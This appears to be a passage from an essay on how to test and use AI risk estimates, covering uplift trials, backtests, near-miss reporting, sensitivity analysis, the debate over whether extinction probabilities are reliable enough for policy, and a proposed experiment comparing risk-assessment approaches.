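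Among programmers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range of 38% less to 9% more. METR considers this estimate unreliable and thinks it probably understates the time saved, because the missing tasks were likely those where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance. Jackson and colleagues expect uplift studies with recruited participants may become the only way to estimate a no-AI baseline. METR's experience suggests that even these studies are becoming less reliable where people already use AI routinely.

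Conflicting damage data can still be used to test predictions of large effects. Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly estimates of harm show no increase. A source that records only a thirtieth of all losses would still show a tenfold rise, as long as that share stays constant. It could not confirm a 30% rise, because an increase that small might only mean that more victims had started reporting.

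Finally, AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal writes that data on deaths from today's AI would be weak evidence about the future systems that people fear. The figure of 247 years assumes that the risk stays constant, which nobody expects.

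### Backtests and uplift trials

Analysts can *backtest* a risk model of a common harm by giving it only older data and comparing its predictions with what happened next. A backtest on ransomware could show that the model gets the scale of damage right, that its 90% ranges are too narrow, or that treating factors as independent makes its totals too low. It can't show that the same method works for pandemics.

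Even for ransomware, a model that matches last year's harm may not predict future harm well. The model's builders know how last year turned out, and a language model that stands in for experts may have been trained on reports of it. Publishing predictions in advance avoids this problem but means waiting a year for the results. Analysts should also compare the model with a simple extension of the past trend, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than one.

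Randomised uplift trials can test a single factor, such as how much AI raises a beginner's chance of success. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing each trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model. But trials are hard to combine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what the comparison group may use and how they score results.

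In their own study for Amazon, the researchers had people with a little relevant education plan attacks with or without an AI model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. The graders estimated each plan's chance of success, but nobody carried out any of the steps. Such a trial makes expert judgement better controlled, but it doesn't test whether experts judge success correctly. The wet-lab trial could test this because its researchers could see whether the cells grew.

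The Amazon study's evidence is weaker still on how much AI improves an existing plan. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised with AI on the second, but no group revised without AI, so part of any improvement could come from the extra day.

Precise trials also need many participants. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% would require about 870, more than five times as many as the wet-lab trial had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter standard of evidence for new causal claims (p below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05), which would raise the number to about 1,470. Even a precise result would settle only one factor in the risk. Parry and colleagues found that the surprising wet-lab result only slightly lowered forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk.

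### Near misses, sensitivity and agreement

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. If one near miss in a hundred turns into an epidemic, a risk of 0.3% a year implies three near misses per decade and a risk of 1.5% implies fifteen, so ten years of good records would probably settle the dispute. But this requires knowing the ratio. If it is one in five hundred, fifteen near misses per decade imply a risk of only 0.3% a year. Near misses can therefore show which barriers are failing and whether the danger is growing, but not how large it is in absolute terms.

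Good records of near misses with AI do not exist yet. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of a neutral body that collects reports companies hesitate to give regulators. They also suggested legal protection for developers who disclose a risk before fixing it.

*Sensitivity analysis* doesn't require data on outcomes. Analysts change one input at a time and see how much the result changes. If doubling an input hardly affects the total, an error in it matters little. If the total changes a lot, they know to study that input next. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and each has a chance of either 1% or 50%, with both values equally plausible. The four possible products are 0.01%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 25%. Their median is 0.5% and their mean is 6.5%, so the same beliefs could produce estimates that differ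 by a factor of 13, depending on which summary is reported.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means mislead when uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Anyone minimising expected loss still needs the mean, even though medians describe a typical case better, because the unlikely case in which the risk is 25% contributes most of the expected loss. Sensitivity analysis can't detect factors the model leaves out.

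Agreement between models is more convincing when the models are independent. In Righetti's full model, published in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI substantially helped science graduates make a virus and plan an attack. These figures are close to the 0.3% and 1.5% given by experts surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). But Righetti co-wrote that survey too. The two estimates also cover different events, since the survey asked about accidents and organised groups as well as lone attackers.

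Independent teams often disagree by orders of magnitude, as they did about the ammonia store, so agreement between them would be informative. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models and combining their results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but AI risk models have no track record on which to base such weights.

When two models give different risk totals but rank safeguards in the same order, the agreement is stronger evidence if they ranked more safeguards. Two models that each rank three safeguards at random will produce the same order one time in six. With six safeguards, the chance falls to one in 720, so agreement would be strong evidence that the match wasn't due to luck. The models could still agree because they share a mistake.

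The evidence required also depends on how people use a risk model. Workshop participants thought many current models give lower bounds on risk, since they cover only some routes to harm. A regulator has good reason to act if a lower bound exceeds the acceptable level of risk, but learns very little about whether the system is safe if the bound is below that level.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

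In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events or with a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. Forecasters have neither for extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as guesses. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

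They also object on grounds of legitimacy. If a government restricts the release of open AI models, it owes the people who lose out a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's unexplained number doesn't provide one.

One argument is that nobody could detect a forecaster who overestimates rare risks. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

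These numbers are huge because the calculation treats the two people as forecasting different events, so luck with the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, the test then needs roughly 110,000 forecasts for the logarithmic score and 80,000 for the Brier score. Only one in a hundred of those questions would concern an event with a probability below 1%, so a test made up only of such questions would need about a thousand. A test can therefore detect a general habit of overestimating rare events. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that somebody who is well calibrated on rare storms and bankruptcies could still be badly wrong about extinction.

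The argument doesn't apply to every AI risk model. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, and they accept that private companies may find extinction forecasts helpful.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public would mistake this for an expert estimate based on evidence, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

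Molly Hickman of Metaculus had already answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), where she argued that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. A related reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion. Screening costs $1 billion a year and halves the annual risk, while strict controls cost $5 billion a year and cut it by 90%. On expected cost, screening is worth buying if the annual risk is above 0.2%, and strict controls are better if it is above 1%. Officials who accept these figures and choose screening are acting as if the risk were between 0.2% and 1%.

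This reply is correct that officials can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't show that a forecaster's number will improve their judgement, though its supporters sometimes suggest it does. It also narrows the question, because officials only need to know whether the risk is below 0.2%, between 0.2% and 1%, or above 1%. The survey's figures of 0.3% and 1.5% both justify screening, but only 1.5% justifies the strict controls.

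*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive justifies precautions. That may be so, but the figure alone doesn't show which precautions are worth taking. The same difficulty arises in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average, while admitting great uncertainty about the risk itself. His calculation works whether the risk is 1% or 30%, but it requires knowing that a project would reduce the risk by that much, which is at least as hard to test as the size of the risk.

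*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts state their ignorance separately, by dividing 100% among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. *Belief* is the share for a catastrophe, and *plausibility* is that share plus ignorance. Lohn's formula for probability divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. An expert with 25% for and 75% against would therefore state the same 25% probability as one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, even though the second expert thinks almost nothing is known.

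That distinction is useful, but such answers are hard to combine. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined belief of 32% if the rest of each expert's answer reflects ignorance, but 4% if it reflects certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that there have been too few catastrophes to show whether these measures are more accurate than probabilities.

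### Choosing without settling the number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of AI Snake Oil, where the essay also appeared, commented that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Analysts who use *robust decision-making* try to meet both demands by looking for a policy that does acceptably under many models, rather than the best policy under one.

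The table shows the total annual cost of the policies in the epidemic example, including the expected loss, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Risk of 0.03% | Risk of 0.3% | Risk of 1.5% | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.3 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Screening | 1.2 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Strict controls | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

Screening is the robust choice because it never costs over $2 billion more than the best policy. A government that looked only at the worst case would choose strict controls, since they cost at most $6.5 billion. It could use either rule without deciding which of the three risk estimates is right.

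But someone has to decide which estimates to include. If the table includes a model that puts the risk above about 2.2%, strict controls have the smallest maximum shortfall. Critics of extinction estimates would leave such a model out, while many AI safety researchers would insist on including it. The method also assumes that screening halves the risk, which officials would also need to test.

### A trial of the three approaches

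An experiment could compare qualitative assessment, direct forecasts and risk models on AI-related harms that happen often enough to be counted. An independent organisation would recruit teams of three people and randomly assign each team one approach. Every team would have 40 hours, the same evidence and the same versions of the same AI tools. The teams would then predict incidents over the next year, such as whether reported ransomware attacks on hospitals will exceed a certain number.

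If every team ranked the possible incidents from most to least likely, the organisers could compare discrimination across all three approaches. To calculate Brier scores for the qualitative teams too, the organisers could ask independent readers to estimate probabilities from every team's report. This would test what a decision-maker learns from a report, although some of the errors would be the readers' own.

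Comparing qualitative assessment with direct forecasts would show what numbers add. Comparing direct forecasts with risk models would show the combined effect of splitting the question into parts and using a formula. A fourth group that splits the question into parts but describes them in words would help separate those two effects.

The organisers would need about 63 teams per approach to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two approaches. Comparing three approaches would require 189 teams of three, or 567 people. If specialists accepted at the same rate as in SaferAI's elicitation, the organisers would have to invite about 2,700. They would probably have to use students or professional forecasters instead.

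The test could use fewer teams if each risk-model team recorded a direct forecast before calculating a total from its model. If the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7, about 20 teams would be enough to detect the same difference. However, a team may adjust its model to match its earlier forecast.

More teams would not make up for too few questions. Suppose one approach's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average, but this advantage has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. Even with unlimited teams, the organisers would need nearly 200 unrelated questions to detect the advantage reliably. No team could build 200 models in the time available, and questions that a single model can answer tend to be related. For example, one unexpected police operation against ransomware gangs could decide the answers to dozens of them. The organisers would therefore have to repeat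 the trial over several years and on several kinds of harm.

Budget decisions require a separate test. The organisers could have each team divide $5 million among a dozen safeguards in a simulated economy, then compare the reduction in losses each team achieves with the best possible reduction. If the simulation multiplies the same factors as some teams' risk models, it will favour those teams. Several outside groups should therefore design the simulations, and some of the simulations should include people playing attackers who respond to the defences.

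A field trial that randomly assigned real companies to follow different teams' spending plans would be more convincing. But if 5% of companies suffer a serious attack each year and a better plan reduces that to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 companies per approach.

Teams might also stray from their assigned approach. A qualitative team can do sums on paper, and a forecasting team can build a small model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of a similar problem when members of a comparison group secretly use AI. The organisers can check teams' notes, but they should still compare teams by the approach they were assigned. The result would show what happens when a regulator requires a risk model, which may differ from what a perfectly executed model could achieve.

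The trial's most serious limitation is that it could not include the rarest harms. If it asked 200 questions about events that each had a 0.3% chance, an average of 0.6 events would occur, too few to compare forecasting accuracy. If risk models did better on ransomware, that would make them more credible for pandemics only to the extent that the two problems are alike.

The organisers could start with a pilot in which AI systems replace the human teams, since the best ones now forecast about as well as leading human forecasters. The pilot would cost little and reveal badly worded questions. But a hundred copies of the same AI system would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would provide much less evidence than a hundred human teams.
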